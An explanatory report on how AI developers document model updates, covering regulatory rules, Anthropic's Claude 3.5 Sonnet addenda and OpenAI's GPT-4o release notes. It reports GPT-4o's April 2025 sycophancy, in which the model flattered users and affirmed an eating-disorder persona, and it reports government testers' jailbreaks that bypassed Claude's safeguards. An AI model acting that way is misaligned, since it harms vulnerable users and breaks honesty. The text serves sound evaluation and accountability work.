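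The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include material changes in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it has access to, for instance through further post-training or new tools.

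If the company causes such a change deliberately, it has to complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. It must send the report to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. The updated report has to include a change log that explains how and why it changed.

Signatories also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. No update is due if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that the company has already assessed.

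OpenAI describes the first exception more loosely than the Code does, as applying when the model's "capabilities" haven't materially changed. The Code also counts changes in behaviour and access. An update that made a model more manipulative without changing its capabilities could therefore qualify for the exception under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's.

The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their model reports and updates only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. OpenAI also publishes details in system cards or other reports "when a model launches", but that wording does not specify whether an update counts as a launch.

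### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House that included a promise to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases", covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial testing. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments don't specify whether an update under an existing name counts as a new release, and companies can leave out small updates because the promise covers only "significant" releases.

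Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment, so an update should get at least some assessment. They also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They did not promise a report for each model or update.

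Companies' summaries of their promises tend to refer to new models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, describes thorough testing "before releasing new models". It is unclear whether this wording covers an update that keeps the old name.

### One update under each rule

Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. In February 2027, its developer gives it extra post-training, which adds 1% to that total, and a new ability to operate a computer by clicking and typing. The name stays the same. The company has revenue of $2 billion, offers Heron in both states and the EU, and has made all the voluntary commitments above, including the EU Code.

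| Rule | What the update requires | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A transparency report, if Heron is "substantially modified" | By release | The report or a card |
| AB 2013 | Training-data information, very probably | Before release | A summary of the data |
| EU AI Act | Current technical documentation | No fixed date | Usually nothing new |
| EU Code, safety chapter | A risk assessment and updated report, if the old justification no longer holds | Before release | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risks |
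| White House, 2023 | Probably nothing | None | Probably nothing |
| Seoul, 2024 | A risk assessment | Before deployment | No separate report |

Whether Heron's update requires a report under the two state laws depends on the company's framework. If the framework used criteria like Meta's, the 1% of extra training would not require a report, but the computer-use ability would if it materially improved Heron's performance in a risk area. The obvious way to check would be to test Heron on cyberattacks, because a model that can operate a computer may be able to carry out steps that it could previously only describe. If the framework had no such criteria, as with OpenAI's, a regulator would have little basis for judging the company's decision on whether to report.

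How the company adds the new ability could also matter. Training Heron to use a computer changes the weights, which clearly modifies the model. If the company only connects the existing weights to software that can click and type, it could argue that it has changed the product but not the model. The state laws don't settle this, but the argument would be much weaker under Meta's criteria and the EU Code, which both cover new tools.

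In the EU, the size of the risk matters more than the size of the update. If Heron's original report already assumed that users would connect it to such software, the justification might still hold, in which case the company would only need to revise its technical documentation. If the report relied on Heron being unable to act on a computer, the company would have to complete a new assessment before release, even though the extra training was small.

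For a developer in this position, publishing is usually the safer choice. The developer needs new test results anyway to decide whether the update is substantial, and an addendum that summarises them and repeats the basic items should satisfy both states. Someone judging a decision not to publish can start with the company's framework. If it contains a test for modified models, they can ask for the results the company used to apply it. If it doesn't, the omission may itself breach SB 53.

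## Writing an addendum, as for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. It documented the upgrade in an addendum to the Claude 3 model card, the second addendum that year.

### From one card to three documents

The Claude 3 card of March 2024 covered three models, from most to least capable: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. In June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which outperformed Opus and was faster and cheaper. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* explains in one sentence that Anthropic did not write a new card because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family".

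That reason concerns where the model came from, not how much had changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Opus. Its knowledge cutoff was April 2024, eight months later than the Claude 3 models'. Anthropic called it "a new model" in the addendum's first sentence.

The last of the June addendum's six pages of results covers catastrophic risk. Anthropic had set numerical "thresholds of concern" before testing the model on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous work. If the model had exceeded one, a council of company staff and outside experts would have considered further tests or stronger protections. Anthropic reported that the model was more capable than Opus in these areas but exceeded none of the thresholds. It did not publish the thresholds or the scores.

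Anthropic's October *Model Card Addendum* is ten pages long, not counting its appendix, and also covers a new small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The upgraded Sonnet still had an April 2024 knowledge cutoff, which suggests new post-training on the same base model, though Anthropic didn't describe the training.

### Two versions with one name

From October 22, "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could mean two versions. In its tables, Anthropic labelled them "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Someone who remembered the June results couldn't tell from the product name that they no longer applied. A label such as "new" also stops being useful at the next upgrade.

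The dated snapshot names are clearer: claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 for the June version and claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 for the October version. Anthropic left them out of the addendum, but they appear in a technical report by US AISI and UK AISI, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, which tested the upgrade before its release. Even that report gives two release dates for the upgrade, October 10 and October 22.

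Anthropic's promises about cards didn't settle whether an upgrade like this needed a new one. *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when the company's latest card was for Claude 2, promised cards with "all future model releases". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 15, 2024 promised them for "significant new models". The company could have argued that an upgrade under an existing name was neither a model release nor a significant new model.

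### The old and new scores

The October addendum starts with abilities, including computer use, coding, vision, refusals and reasoning. It then covers ratings by people who chatted with the models, and ends with safety. Most tables have a column for each version, so readers can compare the versions.

| Test | June version | October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems solved | 33.4% | 49.0% | Better |
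| TAU-bench: airline customer service cases solved | 36.0% | 46.0% | Better |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 59.4% | 65.0% | Better |
| DocVQA: questions about scanned documents | 95.2% | 94.2% | Worse |
| WildChat: toxic prompts refused | 96.4% | 89.2% | Worse |
| WildChat: harmless prompts refused | 11.0% | 5.3% | Better |
| XSTest: harmless prompts refused | 1.7% | 4.3% | Worse |

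SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problem reports from open-source software projects. The model edits the code until it decides it has fixed the problem, and hidden tests then check the result. The 15.6-point gain was the upgrade's main selling point for programmers.

The refusal results are less simple. WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and XSTest checks for excessive caution with prompts such as harmless questions that contain dangerous-sounding words. On WildChat, the October version wrongly refused about half as many harmless prompts, but the share of toxic prompts it didn't refuse tripled, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

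Whether that was a good trade depends partly on how common toxic prompts are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 prompts are toxic. At the WildChat rates, the upgraded model would wrongly refuse about 560 fewer harmless prompts and let through about seven more toxic ones. Most users would notice only the drop in refusals. If some of those seven were requests for help with serious violence, the trade could still be bad.

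On XSTest, however, wrong refusals rose. The October version was more willing to answer ordinary harmless prompts but less willing to answer harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and a general drop in caution can't explain both changes. A company whose customers ask about poisons or weapons for legitimate reasons could have seen more refusals after the upgrade, even though the WildChat figure had improved.

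Anthropic didn't explain any of this. In June, it pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Opus on both correct and incorrect refusals. In October, it referred readers to the table without mentioning that two of the three scores had got worse. The addendum doesn't include the number of toxic prompts in the test, but every score in that row is a multiple of 0.4 points, which would fit a set of 250. With that many prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of 7.2 points.

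All the refusal scores for the older models match the June addendum to the decimal, so Anthropic probably reused them instead of testing those models again. Part of the difference could therefore come from a change in the test.

Anthropic also had specialists try to provoke harmful answers in 14 policy areas and six languages. They found overall harm rates "similar to, but slightly improved over" those of the June version. A model can refuse fewer toxic prompts without giving more harmful help, for instance by steering the conversation elsewhere. But Anthropic didn't publish the harm rates, so readers can't tell how far this finding offsets the refusal results. It did disclose that the model struggled with nuanced requests and ones framed as fiction or roleplay.

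### Checking computer use against existing threat models

The upgrade's main new ability was computer use, in which the model looks at screenshots and then moves the cursor, clicks and types. There was no earlier score to compare against. On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, the October version completed 14.9% when allowed 15 steps and 22% when allowed 50, while people complete about 72%.

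A new ability raises a question that rerunning old tests can't answer, which is whether those tests still cover the ways the model could cause severe harm. Anthropic examined this for three kinds of risk:

- **Weapons.** Anthropic judged that operating a computer would add little extreme risk unless the model also did well on tests of knowledge and skills related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It already ran those tests.
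- **Cyberattacks.** The model could help novices run attack programs by clicking through menus. Anthropic argued that people who needed this much help probably lacked the other knowledge required for an extreme attack.
- **Autonomy.** Anthropic used software engineering tests as an early warning of dangerous autonomy. It didn't think that seeing and clicking on a screen was an important step towards that kind of engineering.

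Anthropic concluded that its existing threat models (its accounts of who might cause harm and how) and its tests were adequate "at this level of capability". That argument is much stronger for a model that completes 15% of computer tasks than for one that completes 70%. Anthropic promised further research as computer use improved, but didn't name a score at which it would reconsider.

The cyberattack argument is the weakest of the three because it depends on an assumption about attackers that Anthropic didn't test. Anthropic's approach is still a useful example for other developers. When an update adds an ability, the addendum should explain why the older risk assessment still applies, and Anthropic gave its reasons in enough detail for others to challenge them.

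Anthropic's specialists also looked for everyday abuse and identified four possible problems, none of them imminent: mass account creation, mass content distribution, evasion of age checks and abusive form filling. To guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model instructions to change its behaviour, Anthropic advised customers to run computer use on a separate virtual machine, limit its access to sensitive data and have a person supervise sensitive tasks.

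### Catastrophic-risk results without scores

Anthropic tested the October version on weapons, hacking and autonomous software engineering before release. It reported "stronger capabilities across all domains" but no ability that required ASL-3, the stricter of the two sets of safeguards and security measures it had defined by then. The addendum contains no scores or thresholds for these tests, so readers can't tell how close the model was to requiring ASL-3.

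The section ends by stating that the models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A new version of that policy had taken effect a week before the release. Under it, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one given a comprehensive assessment. The two conditions were a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning, as in the 2025 version described earlier. The statement in the addendum means that, by Anthropic's count, the new models met neither condition.

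The full protocol required much more than voluntary tests. For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to map the likely threats, test models without their safety training, and forecast how later improvements might change the results. Staff then had to write a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If those two decided to deploy the model, they first had to share the report with the board. Anthropic called its October tests "comprehensive safety evaluations", which a reader could easily mistake for this formal process.

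Anthropic also didn't explain how it had applied the two conditions. In June, it wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the fourfold threshold and that Claude 3 Opus was the last model to go through the full protocol. Opus came out in March 2024, seven months before the upgrade. If Anthropic counted from that release, the October version met the six-month condition and needed the full assessment. The company may have counted from something later, such as another round of testing, but the addendum gives no date or comparison version, so readers can't check the claim.

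The policy change drew criticism. The first version had required an evaluation every three months, so at least one would have been due between the June and October releases. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the objection that the new rule was weaker and that a promise to test models "routinely" was too vague. Anthropic argued that the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. That is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, but a longer interval makes it more important to publish the date of the last full assessment.

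### The government institutes' evaluation

Before the release, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested the upgrade for a limited period and gave Anthropic their initial findings. They ran separate tests of its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards. They compared the October version with the June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

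In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent with software tools, and staff first adjusted the prompts and tools on practice tasks. They tuned this setup mainly for the two Claude versions, which makes the comparison between those versions more reliable than the comparison with OpenAI's models. US AISI and UK AISI published these results for the two versions:

| Test | June version | October version |
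|---|---|---|
| UK: hacking tasks for technical non-experts, solved within 10 attempts | 82% | 90% |
| UK: hacking tasks for apprentices, solved within 10 attempts | 29% | 36% |
| US: public hacking challenges, average success per attempt | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| US: improvement of AI models, relative to the best human result | 46% | 57% |
| UK: software engineering | 64% | 66% |
| UK: general reasoning with tools | 29% | 47% |

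Several of these gains are too small to mean much. There were only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so the rise from 29% to 36% means the upgraded model solved one more. The American institute found no statistically significant difference between the versions in solving its hacking challenges or improving AI models. The largest gain was in general reasoning.

In biology, the American institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The October version generally performed about as well as the comparison models and worse than human experts. With software tools, it slightly outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute didn't publish its biology findings.

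These modest gains are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the upgrade didn't need stronger safeguards. The institutes didn't endorse that conclusion, and warned against taking their results as a sign that any model was safe to release. They also tested a pre-release version and noted that an updated version might perform differently.

Their findings on safeguards were less reassuring. The American institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got answers to most harmful requests in every category it tested. The British institute found that attacks that worked on the June version also worked unchanged on the October version. It had tuned one of these attacks on the June version. On one test set, that attack got the June version to answer 98.7% of requests and the October version to answer 77.8%. When testers could try each request five times, the October figure rose to 97.8%.

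The fall from 98.7% to 77.8% doesn't show that the upgrade was more robust, because an attack usually works best on the model it was designed for. Two other public attacks gave opposite results. One, with up to five attempts, succeeded on 35.7% of requests to the June version and 60.7% of requests to the October version. The other, with up to 20 attempts, fell from 53% to 19%. The upgrade changed which attacks worked best, but the safeguards could still be bypassed. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

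Anthropic mentioned the institutes' testing in its addendum but included none of their results. US AISI and UK AISI published those on November 19 in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the technical report. For the first four weeks, users could therefore read Anthropic's account of improved resistance to adversarial prompts, but not the evidence that known jailbreaks still worked. A developer in this position could include outside testers' main findings on release day, if the testers agree, or add them to the addendum later.

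### Strengths and weaknesses of an addendum

The main advantage of an addendum is that it takes less work to write and read than a new card. Anthropic could leave out the parts of the Claude 3 card that still applied and focus on what had changed. Someone who knew the June version could find the fall in correct refusals in one table. A new card with results only for the October version would not have shown the fall.

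Developers are also more likely to publish something if an addendum takes less work than a full card. If every upgrade needed a full card, companies would have more reason to treat smaller upgrades as too minor to document.

The disadvantages fall mostly on readers, who needed all three documents to understand the October results fully. The October document reports the scores, but the Claude 3 card explains how Anthropic measured refusals and calculated the human ratings, and the June addendum describes the internal coding test.

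Some statements in the Claude 3 card no longer held. For example, its knowledge cutoff date is wrong for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic corrected that date in the October addendum but provided no general list of replaced statements, so readers couldn't tell whether it had checked the rest of the card. This becomes harder to work out with each addendum. Anthropic's documentation site presented all this material as one card, the *Claude 3 model card*, "with an addendum for 3.5".

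Errors can also remain in the original card after an addendum corrects them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 contained wrong figures for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic published the right figures on August 5, 2025, in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the original card until September 2. For those four weeks, people who read only the original card got the wrong figures. The card's change log now records the correction, which is good practice, but Anthropic should have corrected the card on the day it published the addendum.

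A developer can avoid most of these problems by putting the snapshot names on the first page, listing the statements in the original card that no longer apply, and adding a note to that card wherever the new document changes a result. It should also explain each regression. An addendum like this works well for one upgrade to a model with a recent card. After two or three upgrades, a new card that keeps the comparison tables would probably be easier to use.

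### Anthropic's later choices

Anthropic didn't extend the Claude 3 card any further. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Model cards* page lists separate cards for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the Claude 4 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 also has its own entry, although its document is an addendum to the Claude 4 card.

The Opus 4.1 upgrade of August 2025 fixed two of the problems from October 2024. Anthropic gave the model a new number, and the *Claude Opus 4.1* announcement includes the snapshot name, claude-opus-4-1-20250805. In the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company also named its comparison version and explained that Opus 4.1 met neither condition for being "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so its policy required no new catastrophic-risk tests. The claim about the six-month condition was easy to check because Opus 4 had come out less than three months earlier.

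Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to track the model's abilities and check its safety assumptions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, welcomed this decision and agreed that some threshold for a full round of testing was necessary, because a very small update shouldn't require one.

By 2026, Anthropic was writing full cards even for models it presented as upgrades. Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each have one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, calls the model "an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8". Anthropic (2026) did the same for the models it released in September and October. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have separate cards, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one because they are the same model with different safeguards.

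The current Responsible Scaling Policy reflects this practice, describing system cards as documents released with each new model, unlike the periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy why it stopped relying on addenda. California's SB 53 now gives the company a legal reason to put all the required information in one place, but Anthropic published the separate cards of 2025 before that law took effect.

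The newer cards still rely on earlier results, as an addendum does. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Because Haiku 5.5 was well behind the company's best models, Anthropic ran only automated tests of the model's weapons-related abilities and left out the studies with human experts and participants. It had already found that more capable models were below its higher risk thresholds, and concluded that Haiku 5.5 was too. This is a sound way to save effort on capability tests, as long as the weaker model isn't unusually strong in one area. Haiku 5.5 beat two larger models on one part of a biology test, which Anthropic disclosed, explaining why it didn't change the conclusion.

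Anthropic now also publishes some of the numbers that were missing in 2024. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test of real engineering problems, and the company estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Readers can compare the two figures to see how much room remains before the next upgrade.

All these 2026 models had new names or version numbers, so Anthropic's practice doesn't show whether it would write a full card, an addendum or nothing if it again changed a model's weights but kept its name.

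## Publishing release notes alone, as for GPT-4o's later versions

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. It published a system card for the model in August 2024 and an addendum about image generation in March 2025. For its other updates to the ChatGPT version, it published only release notes, without safety results. One of these updates, in April 2025, made GPT-4o flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

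### The versions and their documents

Software developers could pin their applications to any of three dated snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024. The version in ChatGPT changed more often, and developers could use the current one through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI announced most of these changes in its ChatGPT release notes.

| Date | Version | What OpenAI published | Safety results |
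|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | Launch version and first snapshot | Launch announcement | In the system card, 87 days later |
| August 6, 2024 | Second snapshot | No entry in the ChatGPT notes | None under its own name |
| August 12, 2024 | ChatGPT update | A note that users tended to prefer it | None |
| September 3, 2024 | ChatGPT update | A note on uploaded files and memory | None |
| November 20, 2024 | ChatGPT update and third snapshot | A note on writing and uploaded files | None |
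| January 29, 2025 | ChatGPT update | A note on newer knowledge, image analysis, science and emoji | None |
| March 25, 2025 | Image generation added | Addendum to the system card | For images |
| March 27, 2025 | ChatGPT update, also under chatgpt-4o-latest | A note on coding, instructions and style | None |
| April 25, 2025 | ChatGPT update | A note on memory, science and "subtle changes" in its responses | None |
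| April 29, 2025 | April update withdrawn | A note and two longer accounts | None |

OpenAI's count of five major updates doesn't match its release notes, which list six up to April 25. The company didn't name the five, so readers can't tell whether it considered one update minor or left out the one it had just withdrawn.

The notes vary in detail. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the new answers differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. In January 2025, it named five benchmarks on which GPT-4o had improved, without giving scores. The January update also moved the model's knowledge cutoff to June 2024, which made the cutoff date in the system card wrong.

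None of the six notes mentions safety tests. OpenAI later explained that every new version goes through safety checks before release, but the public didn't see the results for these versions.

### What the system card and addendum covered

OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* on August 8, 2024. It deals mainly with Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk with GPT-4o, and draws on tests of several versions of the model. Between early March and late June, more than 100 outside testers tried to provoke harmful behaviour in checkpoints from different stages of training. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, examined GPT-4o after its text-only launch.

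In an appendix, OpenAI compared "current GPT-4o", the text model then in use, with "new GPT-4o", the voice model. When both answered in text, each gave safe answers to 99% of the test prompts. The new model answered 89% of harmless requests, compared with 91% for the current model. It gave safe answers to 98% of prompts about sexual content involving minors, up from 95%, and to 97% of prompts about non-violent crime, down from 99%.

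OpenAI didn't identify either model by a snapshot name. It had released a new snapshot two days before the card, so "current" could mean the May version, the August version or the one in ChatGPT. Four days after the card, OpenAI announced the first update to the ChatGPT version, so the card was up to date for text conversations in ChatGPT for four days at most.

Even the results for the tested model are uncertain, because two copies of the card give different figures. The PDF and web page of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) have the same date, but the PDF lists a 95% rate of safe text answers for the voice model, an 81% rate of answering harmless requests, and 86 tasks in METR's test. The web page lists 99%, 89% and 77 tasks. A change log would have shown which figures were newer.

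OpenAI rated GPT-4o's catastrophic risk "medium" overall, the highest rating at which its rules allowed deployment. Only persuasion reached that level, and barely. GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics were more persuasive than professional human writing in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall. OpenAI rated the model "low" for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomy. With 10 attempts at each hacking task, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level.

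The card also discusses emotional reliance. OpenAI had seen testers write to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, for example "This is our last day together", and planned to study the risk further. The card doesn't report a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users to win their approval.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers the "marginal risks" of image generation, meaning the risks added by the new ability. A reader's notes in Japanese, also titled *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, list its main topics as refusals by the chat model, filters for prompts and finished images, the styles of living artists, pictures of public figures, sexual and violent images, and hidden data that marks an image as AI-generated.

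The addendum covered a new type of output and didn't update the card's results for text. Two days later, OpenAI changed how GPT-4o wrote, coded and followed instructions, and published only release notes for those changes.

### Independent tests of the November 2024 snapshot

OpenAI announced that the November update wrote more naturally and worked better with uploaded files. The next day, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported that the new snapshot scored clearly worse than the August one, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance* (2024). The research group Epoch AI's pages *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* and *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)* show much smaller differences.

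| Tester and test | August snapshot | November snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis: overall quality index | 77 | 71 |
| Artificial Analysis: GPQA Diamond (science) | 51% | 39% |
| Artificial Analysis: MATH | 78% | 69% |
| Epoch AI: overall capabilities index | 127 | 129 |
| Epoch AI: GPQA Diamond | 49% | 48% |
| Epoch AI: MATH Level 5 (hardest problems) | 53% | 50% |

The two groups report nearly the same GPQA score for the August snapshot, but their scores for the November snapshot differ by nine points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point fall. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain the disagreement, as they did in the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers.

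Scores that OpenAI published in a code repository also declined across GPT-4o's versions, according to Coagulopath's blog post *The Fate of GPT-4o*. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 87.2 to 85.7, and the score on GPQA fell from 53.1 to 46.0. OpenAI mentioned only improvements in the release note.

Artificial Analysis also found that the November snapshot produced about 180 tokens (pieces of words) per second, up from 80. It concluded that the snapshot was probably a smaller model, and advised developers not to switch without careful testing. If so, the card's behaviour results would be a poor guide to the November version, because OpenAI had measured them on a different base model. Users couldn't check this, because OpenAI's release note didn't describe the training.

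### The sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI released the next troubled update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. Chief executive Sam Altman said it had "improved both intelligence and personality", as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). At first, the update was available only in ChatGPT, so outside researchers couldn't run large automated tests on it through OpenAI's developer service, as they had with the November snapshot.

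Users soon complained about excessive praise. OpenAI later wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one test that Bloomberg reported, ChatGPT provided affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

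*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, attributed it to too much weight on short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin", but compared the second, from May 2, to a good report on a technical outage.

In the second account, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In some cases, memory of earlier conversations also contributed, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

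OpenAI put the update through its usual checks:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it seemed slightly "off" |
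| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work hadn't become part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

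The A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, was a weak check on this update. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used those ratings as one measure of whether the new model was better. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on such a test.

A few experts had doubts they couldn't measure about an OpenAI update that had good test results. OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

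OpenAI staff watched early usage and feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

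### What OpenAI promised

In its second account, OpenAI promised several changes to testing and communication:

- treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good
- add sycophancy tests to the release process
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
- improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, a published description of how they should behave
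- let some volunteers try certain updates before release
- announce updates to ChatGPT's models even when the changes are subtle, and explain known limitations.

OpenAI didn't promise to publish test results for each update, so it could keep all of these promises and still publish only release notes for a new version.

OpenAI's record over the following months was mixed. On June 6, 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of its reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. However, its release notes have no entry for the snapshot's deployment. On June 7, it listed known limitations for an update to ChatGPT's voice feature, including occasional sounds that resembled advertisements or background music. Its notes for updates to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026 list no known limitations.

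### The case for publishing only release notes

The strongest practical argument for publishing release notes alone is that a system card takes a long time to produce. GPT-4o's card came out 87 days after the model, following four phases of outside testing. Between August 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI updated the ChatGPT version about every seven weeks, and the longest gap between updates was 78 days. If each card had taken as long as the first, every version would have been replaced before its card appeared. If OpenAI had held each update until its card was ready, users would have waited months for improvements, some of which might have made the model safer.

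The updates were also unlikely to make GPT-4o capable of catastrophic harm. The model was well short of dangerous capability, with low hacking scores and no successes in 100 attempts at a test of whether it could copy itself and keep operating without help. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* supports this view, listing GPQA scores of 49% for the launch snapshot and 49% and 48% for the next two. Repeating months of expert testing for a model of about the same ability would have taken specialists away from more dangerous models.

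OpenAI checked each update internally, and publishing the results in a system card would not have changed the model that users received. Frequent, nearly identical cards might also have made important findings harder to notice.

The argument is weakest for persuasion, where GPT-4o had narrowly reached "medium". Training a model on users' approval could plausibly make it more persuasive, and OpenAI didn't say in GPT-4o's release notes whether it had repeated the persuasion test. The later snapshots' science scores can't show whether this happened, because a model can become more persuasive without knowing more.

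### The case against

Critics can accept most of the argument about catastrophic risks and still object to how little OpenAI published about behaviour. By April 2025, the card's refusal results predated at least six updates, and users had no published evidence that those results still held. OpenAI concluded after the incident that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Release notes are also incomplete, because the developer chooses what to mention and has an interest in listing improvements. In November, users learned about the lower benchmark scores from outsiders rather than from the release note. Few outside groups run comparable safety tests within a day of a release, so a fall in correct refusals could go unnoticed for much longer.

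A user made a similar complaint in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about the April update. The user wanted to know how the model differed from day to day, objected that there was "no accountability", and wrote that a Twitter post wasn't enough.

The argument that documenting each update takes too much work relies on the alternative to a release note being a full card. OpenAI had already used a shorter format in the card's appendix, an eight-row table comparing two versions of GPT-4o. It was running safety checks on each update anyway, so a similar table would have required little extra work. It can also publish results without a card, as it did in May 2025, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and put the detailed results on a new web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub.

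The critics have the better case on behaviour. OpenAI could reasonably reuse the system card's results on hacking and autonomy, but with each update it should have published a short comparison of refusals and other safety behaviour across versions.

### Whether a required document would have caught the failure

A requirement to publish a safety document would probably not have stopped the April update by itself. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it would have had no result to report. A document based on the tests it did run would have shown good scores and satisfied trial users, which might have reassured readers when they should have been concerned.

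SB 53 and the RAISE Act came later, but they might not have helped either, because a company could complete the catastrophic-risk assessments they require without testing for flattery.

A safety document would have had a better chance of catching the sycophancy if it had to report a result for each main behaviour in OpenAI's Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy. Whoever prepared the document would have noticed before the release that there was no result for sycophancy. OpenAI could then have run a test or disclosed that it had no result, and either would have given more weight to the expert testers' doubts.

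Requiring OpenAI to describe what it had changed in training could also have helped. Researchers already knew that training on human approval can teach a model to flatter, which is close to how Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy. Someone who read that OpenAI had added a reward for thumbs-up ratings would have known to test for flattery. But publishing this on the day of the release would have gained outsiders little time, because users noticed the problem within days. The information would have been more useful to reviewers before the release, including employees who hadn't worked on the update.

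The clearest remedy was therefore a sycophancy test that could block a release, which OpenAI promised. Publishing the results would let outsiders check that the company had run the test and see whether sycophancy was increasing from one version to the next.

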